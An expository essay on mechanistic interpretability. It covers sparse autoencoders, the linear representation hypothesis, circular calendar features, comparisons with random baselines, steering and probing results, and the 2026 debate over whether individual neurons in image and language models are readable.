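The pentagon shows what the second part does. Its directions again have length 1. When only feature 1 is active, with strength 1, the autoencoder could rebuild h from direction 1 alone, with a penalty of λ. It could rebuild h equally well from 1.62 times each of the two neighbouring directions, but the penalty would be 3.24λ, so training favours the true answer. However, when features 1 and 3 are both active with strength 1, training favours the wrong answer, because direction 2 alone rebuilds h equally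 well with a penalty of only 0.62λ, compared with 2λ for the true answer. The method assumes that few features are active at once and cannot be used to check this.

Lee Sharkey, Dan Braun and Beren Millidge tried a sparse autoencoder on artificial data soon after the toy model appeared. In a comment published with Elhage and colleagues' article, they report that it learned features almost identical to those they had put in. Their first attempt on a small language model was inconclusive. Nobody knows the true features of a language model, and an autoencoder will produce a list of directions whether or not the activations contain such features, so researchers need to compare its results with baselines.

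The penalty can also lead the autoencoder to learn the wrong features. Lewis Smith, then an interpretability researcher at Google DeepMind, gives an example in *The ‘strong’ feature hypothesis could be wrong* (2024). Imagine a model that represents coloured shapes with three colour features and three shape features. A large enough autoencoder may learn nine directions, one for each combination. This lowers the penalty, because a red triangle activates one direction instead of two, but it hides that the model represents colour and shape separately.

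### Three different claims

Smith also separates three claims that researchers often run together:

1. Networks represent some or many of their features as directions (the weak linear hypothesis).
2. Networks represent all or nearly all of their features as directions (the strong linear hypothesis).
3. Each direction has a single meaning that a person can understand by looking at it in isolation (monosemanticity).

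He thought the weak hypothesis had good evidence behind it and the other two claims were probably false. Even a long list of examples like the emotion directions in Claude Sonnet 4.5 would mainly support the weak hypothesis, since other features might take other forms.

The strong hypothesis could be true without monosemanticity. A program that repeats a step ten times needs a counter, and a network might represent such a counter as a direction. Nobody could work out what that direction means from the texts that activate it, because the counter tracks the calculation rather than anything in the text.

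A network may also behave as though it knows something that it doesn't represent anywhere. Smith's example is the chess program AlphaZero, which may choose one move over another because it has searched through many possible continuations. The choice results from the whole search, and no set of activations need represent the reason for it. He worries that the same could be true of goals and deception.

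Adding directions also loses information about which features belong together, which is another problem for the strong hypothesis. "A red triangle and a blue square" and "a blue triangle and a red square" contain the same four features, so adding up their directions gives the same total. Language models can tell such phrases apart, so they must represent more than this sum. *Relational Composition in Neural Networks* (2024) discusses proposed mechanisms for this. Some may still use directions, such as a separate one for "red triangle", but having a direction for each combination takes many more features.

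The word "linear" is ambiguous. Victor Veitch says in his talk *What (and Why) is a Linear Representation?* that he quickly stopped trying to decide whether the hypothesis was true and started trying to understand what it meant. He had found at least three distinct meanings in the literature. The pentagon's representation is linear in one sense, because its compressed list is a sum of feature directions. It is not linear in another sense, because no weighted sum of the two compressed numbers depends on only one of the five features.

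The differences matter for safety. Researchers need only the weak hypothesis to find one worrying feature in a model. But Elhage and colleagues hoped to list every feature and use the list to support claims that a model will never do certain things, such as deliberately deceive people. That would require the strong hypothesis to be true and the listed features to be understandable to people.

### Circles and curves

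The best-known evidence against the strong hypothesis, at least in its original form, comes from Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024). In *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, they grouped similar directions from sparse autoencoders and examined the activations that each group reconstructed. In GPT-2 and Mistral 7B, two fairly small language models, the seven days of the week formed a circle in calendar order, and so did the twelve months.

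Any pair of one-dimensional features takes up two dimensions, just as a circle does, so Engels and colleagues count a feature as genuinely two-dimensional only if it cannot be split into parts that are statistically independent or that never occur together. Latitude and longitude might be independent enough to count as two separate features. The two coordinates of a point on a circle constrain each other, since a point at the far right cannot also be at the top.

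The team then tested whether the circle affects the models' answers. They used 49 prompts such as "Two days from Monday is". Mistral 7B completed 31 correctly, and Llama 3 8B completed 29. The team moved the activations for "Monday" to another day's place on the circle and replaced everything else in those activations with an average. In the early layers, this changed the answer almost as much as replacing all of the activations with the other day's.

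In *Arithmetic in the Wild*, a study from the interpretability company Goodfire, Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026) found that Llama-3.1-8B answers calendar questions by computing an ordinary sum rather than by moving around the circle. Asked which month comes six months after August, the model adds 6 and 8 to get 14, then converts 14 to February. When the team copied the internal result from month questions into ordinary addition problems, the model gave the sum they expected, such as 14, or that sum plus 100, in over 60% of cases. Much of the addition takes place in 28 neurons in one layer, and the model uses the same neurons for weekdays, hours and plain numbers.

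Feucht and colleagues found circles in this calculation, but they repeat every 2, 5 or 10 steps, which suits decimal numbers, rather than every 12. The model still has to read the month from its circular representation before it can add, so this result doesn't contradict the earlier experiment. But it means that an intervention can show that a shape carries information without showing how the model uses the shape.

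Anthropic researchers reported a different curved feature in 2025. When Claude 3.5 Haiku writes text with lines of a fixed width, it has to track how many characters the current line contains. The activations for successive counts lie along a winding curve that spans only a few dimensions.

A curve suggests that the points between the known ones also mean something. Engels and colleagues found some support for this, since "very early on Monday" lies slightly towards Sunday and "very late on Monday" slightly towards Tuesday. In 2026, another Goodfire team fitted a smooth curve through the seven days of the week and found that steering along it changed the model's output smoothly.

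Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026), in *Spokes, not a Ring*, tested the gaps between the weekdays. When they steered Llama-3.1-8B around the circle at an early layer, the output stayed nearly constant close to each day and switched quickly in between. It changed smoothly only when they steered near the end of the network, where activations translate fairly directly into output. Clock times moved a day by at most 6.3° around the circle, about as far as irrelevant phrases such as "very rainy" did, while neighbouring days are 44° to 60° apart. Steering halfway to the next day changed the model's predicted hour by less than 0.02 hours, whereas an equally large change in a direction off the circle shifted it by one to two hours.

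The gaps do not represent uncertainty either. With prompts such as "Usually on Monday, sometimes on Tuesday", the activations mostly stayed in line with one of the two days and moved towards the centre of the circle. Gupta and colleagues conclude that the model has seven separate states that happen to lie in a circle. They add that continuous concepts, such as colour, may behave differently.

If they are right, the seven days of the week look rather like the toy model's pentagon, with seven directions sharing a plane instead of five. But the toy model does not explain why the days fall in calendar order, because it treats features as independent, and the order presumably reflects how the days are related in the training text.

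### Refinement or rescue?

In a 2024 essay in Anthropic's *Circuits Updates*, Olah responded to the discussion of circular features by arguing that a representation is linear if features combine by addition and more intense features have longer vectors. By this definition, a feature can have several dimensions and still be linear. Engels and colleagues accept that their circular features are linear in the sense that they fit within a few dimensions, but not in the sense that each feature is a single direction.

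There is a good case for calling this a refinement. Elhage and colleagues had already discussed multidimensional features in an appendix in 2022, so the idea wasn't invented to deal with the circles. The wider hypothesis also excludes some possibilities. For example, a network could store two numbers in one activation by using the first decimal place for a rounded version of one number and the later places for the other, so that 0.7 and 0.4 become 0.74. The hypothesis excludes this because features stored this way do not combine by addition. Róbert Csordás and colleagues reported in 2024 that small recurrent networks, an older design than the transformer, learn non-linear ways of storing sequences.

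Gupta and colleagues' experiments provide some support for the wider hypothesis, although they were designed to test something else. Changing the text before a weekday mostly shifted all seven days by the same amount, as we would expect if context and weekday combine by addition. Making the text less clear about the day mostly shortened the arrow.

The linear hypothesis has also passed a risky test. Martin Wattenberg and colleagues trained a language model on Othello moves. Linear probes could not read from its activations whether a square held a black or a white piece, but a more complicated probe could. This looked like evidence against the hypothesis. Olah suggested that the model might still be using directions, but for different features. Neel Nanda, an interpretability researcher, then found that the model represents each piece as belonging either to the player whose turn it is or to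 the opponent. A black piece switches between these two categories with every move, so no single direction stands for "black". When Nanda changed the activations along the new directions to represent a different board, the model played legal moves for that board.

But the Othello result also shows why a critic might say the wider definition rescues the hypothesis from counterevidence. When one set of features does not fit, researchers can look for another. Elhage and colleagues say that whether a representation is linear depends on what one takes the features to be, and that even non-linear codes can count as linear "with more exotic features". If researchers may choose both the features and their shapes after seeing the activations, they can probably describe almost anything as linear, just as astronomers could describe almost any planetary path as some combination of circles.

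The refinement seems legitimate when researchers say in advance which features they expect and how these should combine, as Olah partly did for Othello. It helps much less with the plan to list every feature, because that plan relied on the narrower claim. Engels and colleagues expect a sparse autoencoder to break a circle into many separate directions. Someone who checked those directions one at a time could understand each one and still miss the circle.

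## What sparse autoencoders found, tested against baselines

Anthropic used a sparse autoencoder to find a direction for the Golden Gate Bridge in one of its models, then strengthened that direction until the chatbot kept mentioning the bridge. *Use Sparse Autoencoders to Discover Unknown Concepts* (Peng, Movva and colleagues, 2025) gives this as an example of why the method caused so much excitement. Successes like this can lead people to conclude too quickly that the features are real.

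### A no-miracles argument for features

Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, turn this thought into an explicit argument. They apply the no-miracles argument twice, first to networks and then to researchers' explanations of networks:

1. Well-trained networks make accurate predictions about data they have never seen.
2. This would be a miracle if nothing inside them matched real patterns in the world, so they probably contain representations that researchers can discover.
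3. Suppose that an explanation of a network correctly predicts its activations at each layer, and that interventions confirm what those activations represent.
4. It would be a miracle if such a successful explanation were badly wrong, so it probably describes roughly how the network works.

The first half seems right, but it doesn't establish whether the network stores its representations as directions or whether an autoencoder has found them. The second half is a high standard, because an explanation has to be right about each layer, not only the final answer. Ayonrinde and Jaburi think that Neel Nanda and colleagues' account of a small network that does clock-style arithmetic meets this standard. They add that some other explanations are less accurate layer by layer, and noticeably change a model's performance when researchers substitute them for part of its computation.

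Meeting a standard is impressive only if a wrong explanation would probably have failed it. Historians cannot rerun the nineteenth century to see how often a false theory of heat would have done as well as caloric, but interpretability researchers can run a similar test. They can apply their methods to an untrained network, or replace the features with random directions, and compare the scores.

### Networks that have learned nothing

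Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, trained sparse autoencoders on several open language models from the Pythia family, with between 70 million and 6.9 billion parameters. They also trained autoencoders on copies of these models whose weights they had replaced with random numbers. They took 100 features from each autoencoder. Another language model, Llama 3.1 70B, wrote a description of each feature from texts that activated it, then used the description to judge whether marked words in other texts activated it too. A score of 0.5 means the judgements were no better than guessing, and 1 means they were perfect.

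For the largest model tested, the scores for the trained and random networks overlapped. Overly generous scoring does not explain the overlap, because the scores fell almost to chance when the team gave each word a new set of random numbers every time it appeared.

One possible reason for the overlap is that a random network still responds consistently to its input. The word "coffee" is rare and produces related activations each time it appears, so an autoencoder trained to pick out rare, consistent patterns can learn a feature for it. That feature would correctly describe the text but would not show anything the network had learned.

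Heap and colleagues did find a difference between trained and random networks when they measured how widely each feature's activity spread over tokens (words or pieces of words). In random networks, most features responded to one token or a few. In trained networks, features in later layers responded to a wider range, as we would expect if they stood for more abstract concepts. The ordinary scores also separated trained from random networks better when the models were small. So training changes what an autoencoder finds, but a good description score is poor evidence of that change, especially in larger models.

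### Random directions

In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) first tested four autoencoder designs on artificial activations whose true features they knew. They packed 3,200 features into 100 dimensions, with about 20 active at a time. When all the features were equally common, one design found 99.9% of them and the other three found almost none.

The team then made some features much more common than others, as they probably are in real text. The best design now found 43% of the features and the others 7–9%, nearly all of them among the most common. All four designs reproduced about 71% of the variation in the activations, so it was impossible to tell from the reconstruction scores which had found the most features.

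Nobody knows which features an autoencoder should find in a real language model, so for Gemma 2 2B, a small open model from Google, the team compared ordinary autoencoders with three restricted versions. In the first, they fixed the directions at random and trained only the part that sets how much of each direction to use. In the second, they fixed random weights in the part that detects features, so chance largely determined which texts activated each entry. In the third, the directions could move during training, but only within 37° of their random starting points.

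The table gives results for one design at a middle layer. Probing measures how well one or five entries identify a concept, such as the topic of a news story. Editing measures whether changing some entries can change the model's answer about one fact, such as which country Paris is in, without changing its answers about related facts, such as which language Parisians speak.

| Test | Fully trained | Directions within 37° of random | Directions fixed at random | Detectors fixed at random |
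|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of variation reproduced | 0.85 | 0.79 | 0.57 | 0.48 |
| Probing with one entry (guessing = 0.5) | 0.72 | 0.66 | 0.69 | 0.64 |
| Probing with five entries | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.80 | 0.73 |
| Editing | 0.72 | 0.73 | 0.55 | 0.64 |

Korznikov and colleagues conclude that their baselines match trained autoencoders. The 37° version does match them on editing, and nearly matches them on automated description scores, with 0.88 against 0.90. But that version is less random than it sounds. The 37° limit lets a direction of length 1 have a component of 0.8 along its random starting point and a component of 0.6 along a real feature at right angles to that starting point, since 0.8² + 0.6² = 1. In Gemma's 2,304 dimensions, two random directions typically overlap by only about 1/√2304, or 0.02, so each direction can overlap with a real feature about 29 times as much as chance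 would produce.

Directions fixed at random are a fairer baseline, and they do much worse at reconstruction. They are also worse at editing than their scores suggest, because an edit that changed nothing should score about 0.5. It would fail to alter the target fact but leave all the others intact. Compared with that score, random directions achieve very little and trained ones a moderate amount. At a later layer of the same model, the trained autoencoder scored 0.51 and the random versions 0.49, probably because none of them could make the edits.

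Across two models and three layers, the trained autoencoders beat the handicapped ones by a statistically significant margin in all 30 comparisons of reconstruction, 21 of 30 of one-entry probing, and 20 of 30 of editing. One-entry probing seems a particularly weak test because the autoencoder has 73,728 entries, and some will match a given concept by luck, much as enough epicycles will match almost any path.

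### Dictionaries of different sizes

The number of directions a researcher lets an autoencoder learn affects which features it finds. *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (Leask, Bussmann and colleagues, 2025) compared autoencoders with between 768 and 98,304 directions, all trained on the same layer of GPT-2 Small.

They first took directions one at a time from a list of 1,536 and added them to a list of 768. Directions unlike any already on the shorter list usually improved its reconstruction, so the shorter list had lacked some information. For example, the longer list had a direction for the phrase "make sure" and the shorter one had nothing similar. By the team's measure of similarity, 657 of the 1,536 directions were new in this way. Most of the others overlapped with directions already on the shorter list and made its reconstruction worse, because it then represented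 the same information twice.

Longer lists have another problem, which is that a single direction can combine several others. Leask and colleagues took an autoencoder with 49,152 directions and trained a second autoencoder to rebuild each of them from a list of 2,304, using about four at a time. The direction for Albert Einstein split into directions for science, famous people, Germany, astronomy, electricity and words beginning with a capital E. Given only the descriptions of a direction's parts, GPT-4o-mini picked the right direction out of five 73% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing.

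The parts also resembled directions that an ordinary autoencoder of similar size finds. "Einstein" is therefore a single feature in one dictionary and a combination of features in another, much as Lewis Smith had predicted with his example of red triangles. But the decomposition leaves about 45% of the variation in the large dictionary's directions unexplained, so "Einstein" may include something that none of its parts contains.

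A realist could reply that both dictionaries are right, just as a biologist can sort the same animals by species or by family. This is a reasonable defence of individual features, but it doesn't support the hope of listing every feature of a model, because how many features there are and which count as basic would depend on a setting the researcher chose.

### Running the model on the reconstruction

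If an autoencoder captured everything important in a layer, the model should work just as well with the reconstruction in place of the real activations. Researchers usually report how much of the model's performance this replacement preserves, on a scale where 100% means no loss and 0% means the model does only as well as it would with all the layer's activations set to zero. Leask and colleagues' list of 768 directions scored 91.5%, and their list of 1,536 scored 94.2%.

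Scores this high can still mean serious damage, because setting a whole layer to zero is so destructive that even a small fraction of its effect matters. Suppose that a model's average loss (a measure of how badly it predicts the next token) is 3 normally and 11 with the layer at zero. A score of 94% then means a loss of 3 + 0.06 × 8 = 3.48. The model would typically give the correct next token only about 62% (e^−0.48) of the probability it gave before. When Leask and colleagues instead set the bottom of the scale by replacing the activations with their average, the same two autoencoders scored 87.6% and 91.5%.

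The errors are also concentrated in particular kinds of text. On texts where the longer list's "make sure" direction was active, the shorter list's reconstruction error rose from 2.70 to 3.29, about twice the increase for the longer list. So some of the information a reconstruction loses is about specific concepts, and someone who sees only the dictionary cannot tell which ones. This is a problem for Ayonrinde and Jaburi's argument, whose premise is that the explanation predicts the activations very well.

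### Steering

Interventions are better evidence than descriptions, because a direction could match a concept in the text without affecting what the model does. *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins* (Ronge, Maier and Eberhardt, 2026) tried to reproduce Anthropic's steering results with public autoencoders for Llama 3.1 8B.

The first example, a feature for coffee, worked well. It responded to coffee in English, German and Japanese, and responded more strongly when the text was more closely about coffee. Turning the feature up changed the model's stated favourite drink from a margarita to coffee. Turning it down stopped the model from mentioning coffee, even when a prompt about a Brazilian crop at breakfast strongly suggested it. Features for sadness, for lists and for phrases like "would have" also had the expected effects.

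Other features behaved less predictably. A small increase in a tennis feature changed the model's favourite sport from baseball to soccer, and a larger increase changed it to tennis. A feature for coffee and health made the model choose coffee at a strength of 5 but hot tea at 6. A feature labelled as being about pigeons made the model give the American robin as an example of a bird.

Ronge and colleagues also found five features about coffee in a single layer. For each feature, they chose ten words that fit its description, then compared how strongly all five features responded. The feature with the matching description responded most strongly in only two of the five sets of words. A feature described as being about climate change was active on over 96% of all tokens.

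The feature that gave the paper its title was labelled "references to coffee", but it responded to "coff" in any word, including "coffin". When the team turned it down and asked about a funeral, the model wrote "casket" instead of "coffin". The effect of steering matched what the feature responded to, and only the label was wrong. The model apparently uses this direction for the letters "coff" rather than for coffee, so a safety researcher relying on the label would have been misled.

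These experiments show that failures are easy to find, but not how common they are, because the team mostly chose its examples by hand and reported a single continuation for each setting. Peng and colleagues summarise a more systematic comparison from 2025, in which Zhengxuan Wu and colleagues tried to make a model mention each of 500 concepts while still answering the user fluently. Asking for the concept in the prompt and training the model further both worked better than steering with an autoencoder's feature.

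Prompting is a demanding baseline for tools that control a model, but a poor test of whether a feature exists, because a model can follow instructions about coffee however it represents coffee. Comparing the feature with another direction is more informative. In *Progress Update #1 from the GDM Mech Interp Team* (Google DeepMind, April 2024), Arthur Conmy and Neel Nanda reported that a single autoencoder feature for anger steered GPT-2 XL better than an anger direction from earlier work, but their results for weddings were mixed.

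### Detecting harmful intent

In 2025 Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues on Google DeepMind's interpretability team tested autoencoders on a practical safety problem, detecting harmful intent in users' requests. They were particularly interested in requests unlike the training examples. One might expect autoencoders to help here, because an ordinary probe can rely on an accidental property of its examples, such as their wording, whereas a feature that really stood for harmful intent should work on any harmful request.

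The autoencoder-based detectors did worse than plain linear probes, which took little compute and worked very well. Partly because of this result, the team lowered the priority of basic research on sparse autoencoders.

*Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues, 2025) found much the same on a larger scale. The team compared probes on 113 classification tasks, such as deciding whether a name belongs to a basketball player, and repeated the comparison with little data, unbalanced data and incorrect labels. Autoencoder features gave no consistent advantage in any of these conditions. The team's summary, *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing*, adds that an autoencoder's reconstruction error may be a poor guide to how useful it is.

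Peng and colleagues point out that a reconstruction cannot contain more information than the activations it came from, so a probe on the real activations has an advantage. This explains why autoencoders might lose, but it hardly defends them, because researchers used them expecting them to organise the information better.

The result is bad for autoencoders but fairly good evidence for the weak linear hypothesis, because the success of linear probes means that information about harmful intent is available along some direction in activation space. Researchers found a useful direction, as they did for emotions in Claude Sonnet 4.5, by starting with labelled examples of the concept they wanted.

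### Discovering unknown concepts

Starting with labelled examples works only if you already know what you are looking for. Peng and colleagues defend autoencoders on this basis. They argue that the negative results all concern *known* concepts, which somebody has to name before detecting or steering towards them, and that autoencoders are much better at suggesting *unknown* ones.

One of their examples is an earlier study in which several of the same researchers looked for concepts that predict how many people engage with a news headline. They trained an autoencoder on numerical representations of the headlines, selected the features that best predicted engagement, and had a language model describe them. This method produced more statistically significant hypotheses than topic models, counts of word sequences or asking a language model directly, and human raters found them more helpful. Autoencoders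 did beat baselines here, but the hypotheses were about headlines and readers rather than how a language model works.

Their other main example does concern a language model. Jack Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic studied how a model writes rhyming couplets, using a close relative of the sparse autoencoder. After a first line ending in "grab it", features for "rabbit" and for words that rhyme with "it" were active before the model had written any of the second line. The model then ended that line with "rabbit". This suggested that it had planned the rhyme, and the team confirmed this with interventions.

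Few people would have thought to build a probe for "rabbit" at that point in the poem. The dictionary gave researchers a place to look, which they then tested with interventions. Even an unreliable dictionary can be useful this way, because later experiments can rule out its bad leads. Caloric theory may have helped Laplace in a similar way when he worked on the speed of sound.

But the distinction between known and unknown concepts is less clear than Peng and colleagues suggest. Kantamneni and colleagues also tested autoencoders on discovery tasks, such as finding misleading correlations and poor-quality data. The autoencoders looked promising at first, but simple methods without them achieved similar results. The case for using autoencoders for discovery therefore depends on a few successful applications, and each new one needs its own comparison with simple methods.

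### Which findings beat their baselines

Trained autoencoders clearly beat random directions at reconstructing activations and, at a middle layer of Gemma, at editing facts. They find more abstract features in trained networks than in random ones, and they have produced better hypotheses about headlines than older methods. They have not beaten plain probes at detecting known concepts, or prompting at steering. Their automated description scores, which researchers have often used to argue that features are meaningful, are nearly the same for trained and random networks when the model is large. Most of these comparisons used models that are small by present standards, so results for the largest models could differ.

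Ayonrinde and Jaburi's argument therefore mainly supports particular explanations, such as the planned rhyme, when they predict something surprising and an intervention confirms it. The intervention needs a baseline too, since a large enough change in an unrelated direction might also disrupt the rhyme. A neuron-based explanation of the same behaviour might also pass the test, in which case the success would not favour the autoencoder's features over the neurons. The argument gives much less support to the rest of the dictionary, because a successful experiment on "rabbit" is no evidence about thousands of untested features.

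## The 2026 dispute over whether single neurons are readable

Researchers turned to sparse autoencoders because single neurons seemed impossible to read. The best-known evidence for this came from *Zoom In*, a study of InceptionV1 that Nick Cammarata wrote with Olah and others. In October 2026, Cammarata argued in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that they had misread this evidence and that researchers can study neurons directly. Cammarata, now at Goodfire, presents this as a working hypothesis.

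### Cats, cars and V shapes

Cammarata now thinks the neuron for cats and cars detects a V shape. The technology journalist 高 (2026) reports in *推翻一切！Nick Cammarata 万字长文宣告，AI 不是黑箱，99% 神经元清晰可见* that fox faces, jets of flame and the V-shaped spray from a fireboat also activate it, and that round things such as balls and wheels suppress it.

Cammarata blames the original mistake on the method. To see what a neuron responds to, researchers adjust an artificial image until it activates the neuron as strongly as possible. InceptionV1 had learned from many photographs of cats and dogs, so this procedure tended to add whiskers and fur whatever the neuron's function. His team changed the procedure so that the artificial image must activate the network along the same path as real photographs. They also looked at what suppresses each neuron.

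We can test the new reading by checking whether the neuron responds to V shapes that are neither cats nor cars. It responds to fox faces and flames, which supports the reading, and it should also respond to an open pair of scissors. It is less clear why it responds to cat legs, unless they also form a V.

The evidence for superposition was a circuit, or set of connected neurons, that seemed to spread a car feature over dog neurons. Cammarata writes that "it was the only one we showed, and the only one I ever saw", and he knows of no second published example. His team traced the signals through this circuit and switched off connections one at a time. They concluded that the dog neurons actually detect objects that face the camera and look the same on both sides, as dogs and cars in photographs often do. The signal then goes to separate circuits for dogs and cars.

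In the original interpretation, the network stored the car feature among the dog neurons so that later neurons could recover it. Cammarata found no later neuron that reads the combination needed to recover it. If he is right, the published example is no longer evidence for superposition, though InceptionV1 might still use superposition somewhere.

### More room and less room

The last layer of InceptionV1 was the hardest to understand, and researchers thought only about 5% of its neurons were understandable. Cammarata attributes this to faults in the network's design that made its later layers overflow. He trained a network of the same size on the same images, but with a more modern design, and found 99–100% of the last layer's neurons easy to interpret. He also trained versions across a 300-fold range of sizes. In small versions, a single neuron might respond to many kinds of car, while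 larger versions had neurons for particular kinds.

This is good evidence that a network can classify images well without mixing unrelated things in its neurons. It is weaker evidence about the original InceptionV1, because the design changed. Cammarata also retrained the original design and followed the least readable neurons he could find, and he reports that they had expanded to respond to reasonable neighbouring features. But what counts as reasonable or easy to interpret is a matter of judgement.

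Cammarata then tested the network with far too few neurons in one layer. According to 高, he cut an early layer of InceptionV1, which information cannot bypass, from 480 neurons to 10 and retrained the network from scratch. All 10 neurons were readable, though superposition might lead us to expect them to be full of unrelated features. One had merged ten detectors for curves at different angles into a general detector of curves and rings.

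The experiment is less decisive than it looks. In the toy model, superposition helps only when features are rarely active. Curves and circles appear in almost every photograph, so the toy model would not predict much superposition in this layer either. Squeezing a layer that handles thousands of rare things, such as people's names, would be more informative.

### Recursive generalization

Cammarata still has to explain why so many neurons appear to mix unrelated things. He thinks that neurons grow during training like trees, with new responses branching off from old ones, and he calls this *recursive generalization*. For example, one neuron in a language model first detected "iy", then "diy", and then "do it yourself", which does not contain "iy". Anyone who saw only the first and last stages would think the neuron detected two unrelated things.

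The superposition account holds that a network puts two things together in a neuron merely because they rarely interfere, and that another pair would have worked just as well. A researcher would therefore learn almost nothing from the pairing. If Cammarata is right, each step behind the pairing has a reason, and a researcher can understand the neuron by following the steps.

But a clever person could link almost any random list of things through plausible steps. In 高's illustration, a neuron for rapeseed flowers spreads to yellow things, round things and dogs in flower fields, and ends up responding to broccoli. Supporting this account requires evidence from training that the intermediate steps came first. Cammarata says he has watched neurons grow and has found this pattern everywhere he has looked. A useful control would be to mix texts that activate two unrelated neurons and see how often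 an investigator finds a single theme in the mixture.

### Language models

A language model's neurons are in blocks called *MLPs*. Each neuron has a fixed output vector, which the block multiplies by the neuron's activation and adds to the residual stream. In most current models, activations can be negative or positive, so Cammarata treats the two signs, or *poles*, of a neuron separately.

In a preliminary audit of Alibaba's open model Qwen3-32B, he estimated that roughly 90% of poles have one main function, about 7% have two related functions, and 2–4% are not yet understood. In 2023, a project he started at OpenAI found only about 1.7% of neurons in an older model interpretable, even by the project's most generous measure.

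He warns that the 90% depends on the choice of thresholds. For instance, a neuron for the *Titanic* also responds weakly to other voyages and to steam engines, which could count as part of the same job or as additional jobs. He gave a figure partly because early readers felt lost without one.

Before Feucht and colleagues traced calendar arithmetic to 28 neurons, others had found neurons useful for studying language models. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) measured how many neurons Llama 3.1 8B needs to make a verb agree with its subject, as in "the athlete that the managers like". They ranked neurons by their estimated effect on the choice between "like" and "likes", kept the highest-ranked ones, and set the rest to their average activations. Keeping about 200 of the model's roughly 459,000 neurons preserved nearly all of its preference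 for the correct form.

Circuits built from neurons were about as small as circuits built from autoencoder features. Earlier comparisons had made neurons look much worse, partly because researchers had used the MLP's output, in which the contributions of all its neurons are added together. Circuits built from the neurons themselves were about 100 times smaller than circuits built from that output, and a better way of estimating each neuron's effect closed the rest of the gap with autoencoder features.

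Arora and colleagues also asked the model for the capital of the state containing Dallas. They traced the answer to 257 neurons, picked out 23 with especially meaningful descriptions, and sorted those 23 into six groups, such as "Texas" and "say a capital". Suppressing the Texas group made the model name the capital of another state. Steering changed the model's top answer for five of the six groups. The experiments show that some neurons have clear roles and affect the answer. But the team selected the 23 by hand, and says that a reasonably complete circuit still has too many neurons for a person to interpret easily.

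### Strong activations and their outputs

*Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), a companion study to Cammarata's essay, looked more systematically at the neurons of a whole model, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B. In this *mixture-of-experts* model, each layer's neurons form groups called experts, and a router sends each token to only a few of them. Setting the weakest 92.2% of expert-neuron activations to zero for each token raised the model's loss by only 2.9%. If the loss had been 2, for example, it would have risen to 2.058, and the model would typically give the correct next token about 94% of the probability it gave before.

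They then had AI agents investigate neurons and write a short description of each. Given the description, another model could tell text that activated the neuron from random text 95% of the time. That test is fairly easy, since a rough idea of the topic may be enough to pass it. Heap and colleagues got good description scores even from random networks.

The other two tests were harder. In one, the team predicted a neuron's strong activations from its description and used the predictions in place of the real values. This repaired 73% of the repairable damage from switching the neuron off. In the other, they used the descriptions to write texts that activated neurons more strongly than anything in a collection of 10 billion tokens. Descriptions that only summarised known examples would probably not have helped them write such texts.

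Most neurons had a single role or one that mattered far more than the rest, but Tigges and colleagues accept that some are genuinely polysemantic. One neuron that mainly handles Colorado also has a rare role involving tornadoes. This example fits both accounts, since Cammarata could point out that "Colorado" and "tornado" both end in "-ado", while a defender of superposition could say that the two rarely appear together.

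In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) at Anthropic studied what neurons add to the residual stream as well as what activates them. They used the J-lens, a technique that shows which words an activation disposes a model to say, and found that a neuron contributes two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled.

One of their examples is a neuron in Llama 3.1 8B that responds to questions about a password-cracking program and about who wrote the fourth Gospel. This neuron is polysemantic if judged by what activates it. But it contributes the name "John" in both cases, because the program is John the Ripper and the Gospel's author is John. An automated description of what activates the neuron does not mention the name.

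This is a serious problem for the usual superposition account of neurons. If a network spread "cat" and "car" over the same neurons, each neuron's output vector should contain a little of both, and the unwanted parts should cancel when the network adds the vectors together. Shone and Dunlap rarely found such mixtures, but their method could miss a second part of a vector if it does not correspond to particular words.

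They also addressed an older objection, that a model's knowledge of a single fact is spread over many neurons. They confirmed that making a model get a fact wrong usually requires changing many neurons. But these neurons generally represented concepts related to the fact, so a fact can be spread over many neurons and still be readable.

### What the critics say

*MIT Technology Review* collected several objections to Cammarata's essay (summarised in *Media Monitor*, 2026). Chris Potts of Stanford University said the essay is little more than a hunch and doesn't make the underlying problems easier. Neel Nanda found the work interesting but didn't think it significantly changed the overall picture of interpretability. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit that does theoretical work on AI safety, wrote that researchers understand less than 0.01% of the inner workings of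 the best models, and that the essay gives the public an unrealistic picture.

Potts's criticism was fairer in October than it is now, since the two November studies supplied much of the missing evidence. But Hilton is still right that someone could know what every neuron detects and have no idea how a few hundred thousand of them together produce an answer. Cammarata himself told the magazine that some people had taken his claims too far, and that it is still an open question how much combinations of neurons matter.

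To measure how many neurons matter at once, *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) repeated the test by Tigges and colleagues on 23 open models with 270 million to 35 billion parameters. It reports how many neurons each model has to keep on each token for the loss to rise by no more than 2.9%. The table gives the results for four families of *dense* models, which use all of their neurons on every token.

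| Family | Parameters, smallest to largest | Increase in parameters | Neurons needed per token | Increase in neurons needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 270 million to 27 billion | 100-fold | 14,000 to 286,000 | 20.5-fold |
| Qwen3 | 0.6 to 14 billion | 23-fold | 31,000 to 187,000 | 6.1-fold |
| OLMo | 1 to 7 billion | 7-fold | 45,000 to 105,000 | 2.3-fold |
| Granite | 2 to 8 billion | 4-fold | 121,000 to 170,000 | 1.4-fold |

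In every family, larger models need a smaller share of their neurons but a larger number. For Gemma 3, the share falls from 37.9% to 21.5%, while the total number of neurons grows 36-fold. Larger models therefore look easier to read if we count the share and harder if we count the number. The number matters more for someone trying to explain a particular answer. If 3% of the 286,000 neurons that the largest Gemma model needs were not understood, a share close to Cammarata's estimate for Qwen3-32B, the model would still use more than 8,000 unexplained neurons on every token.

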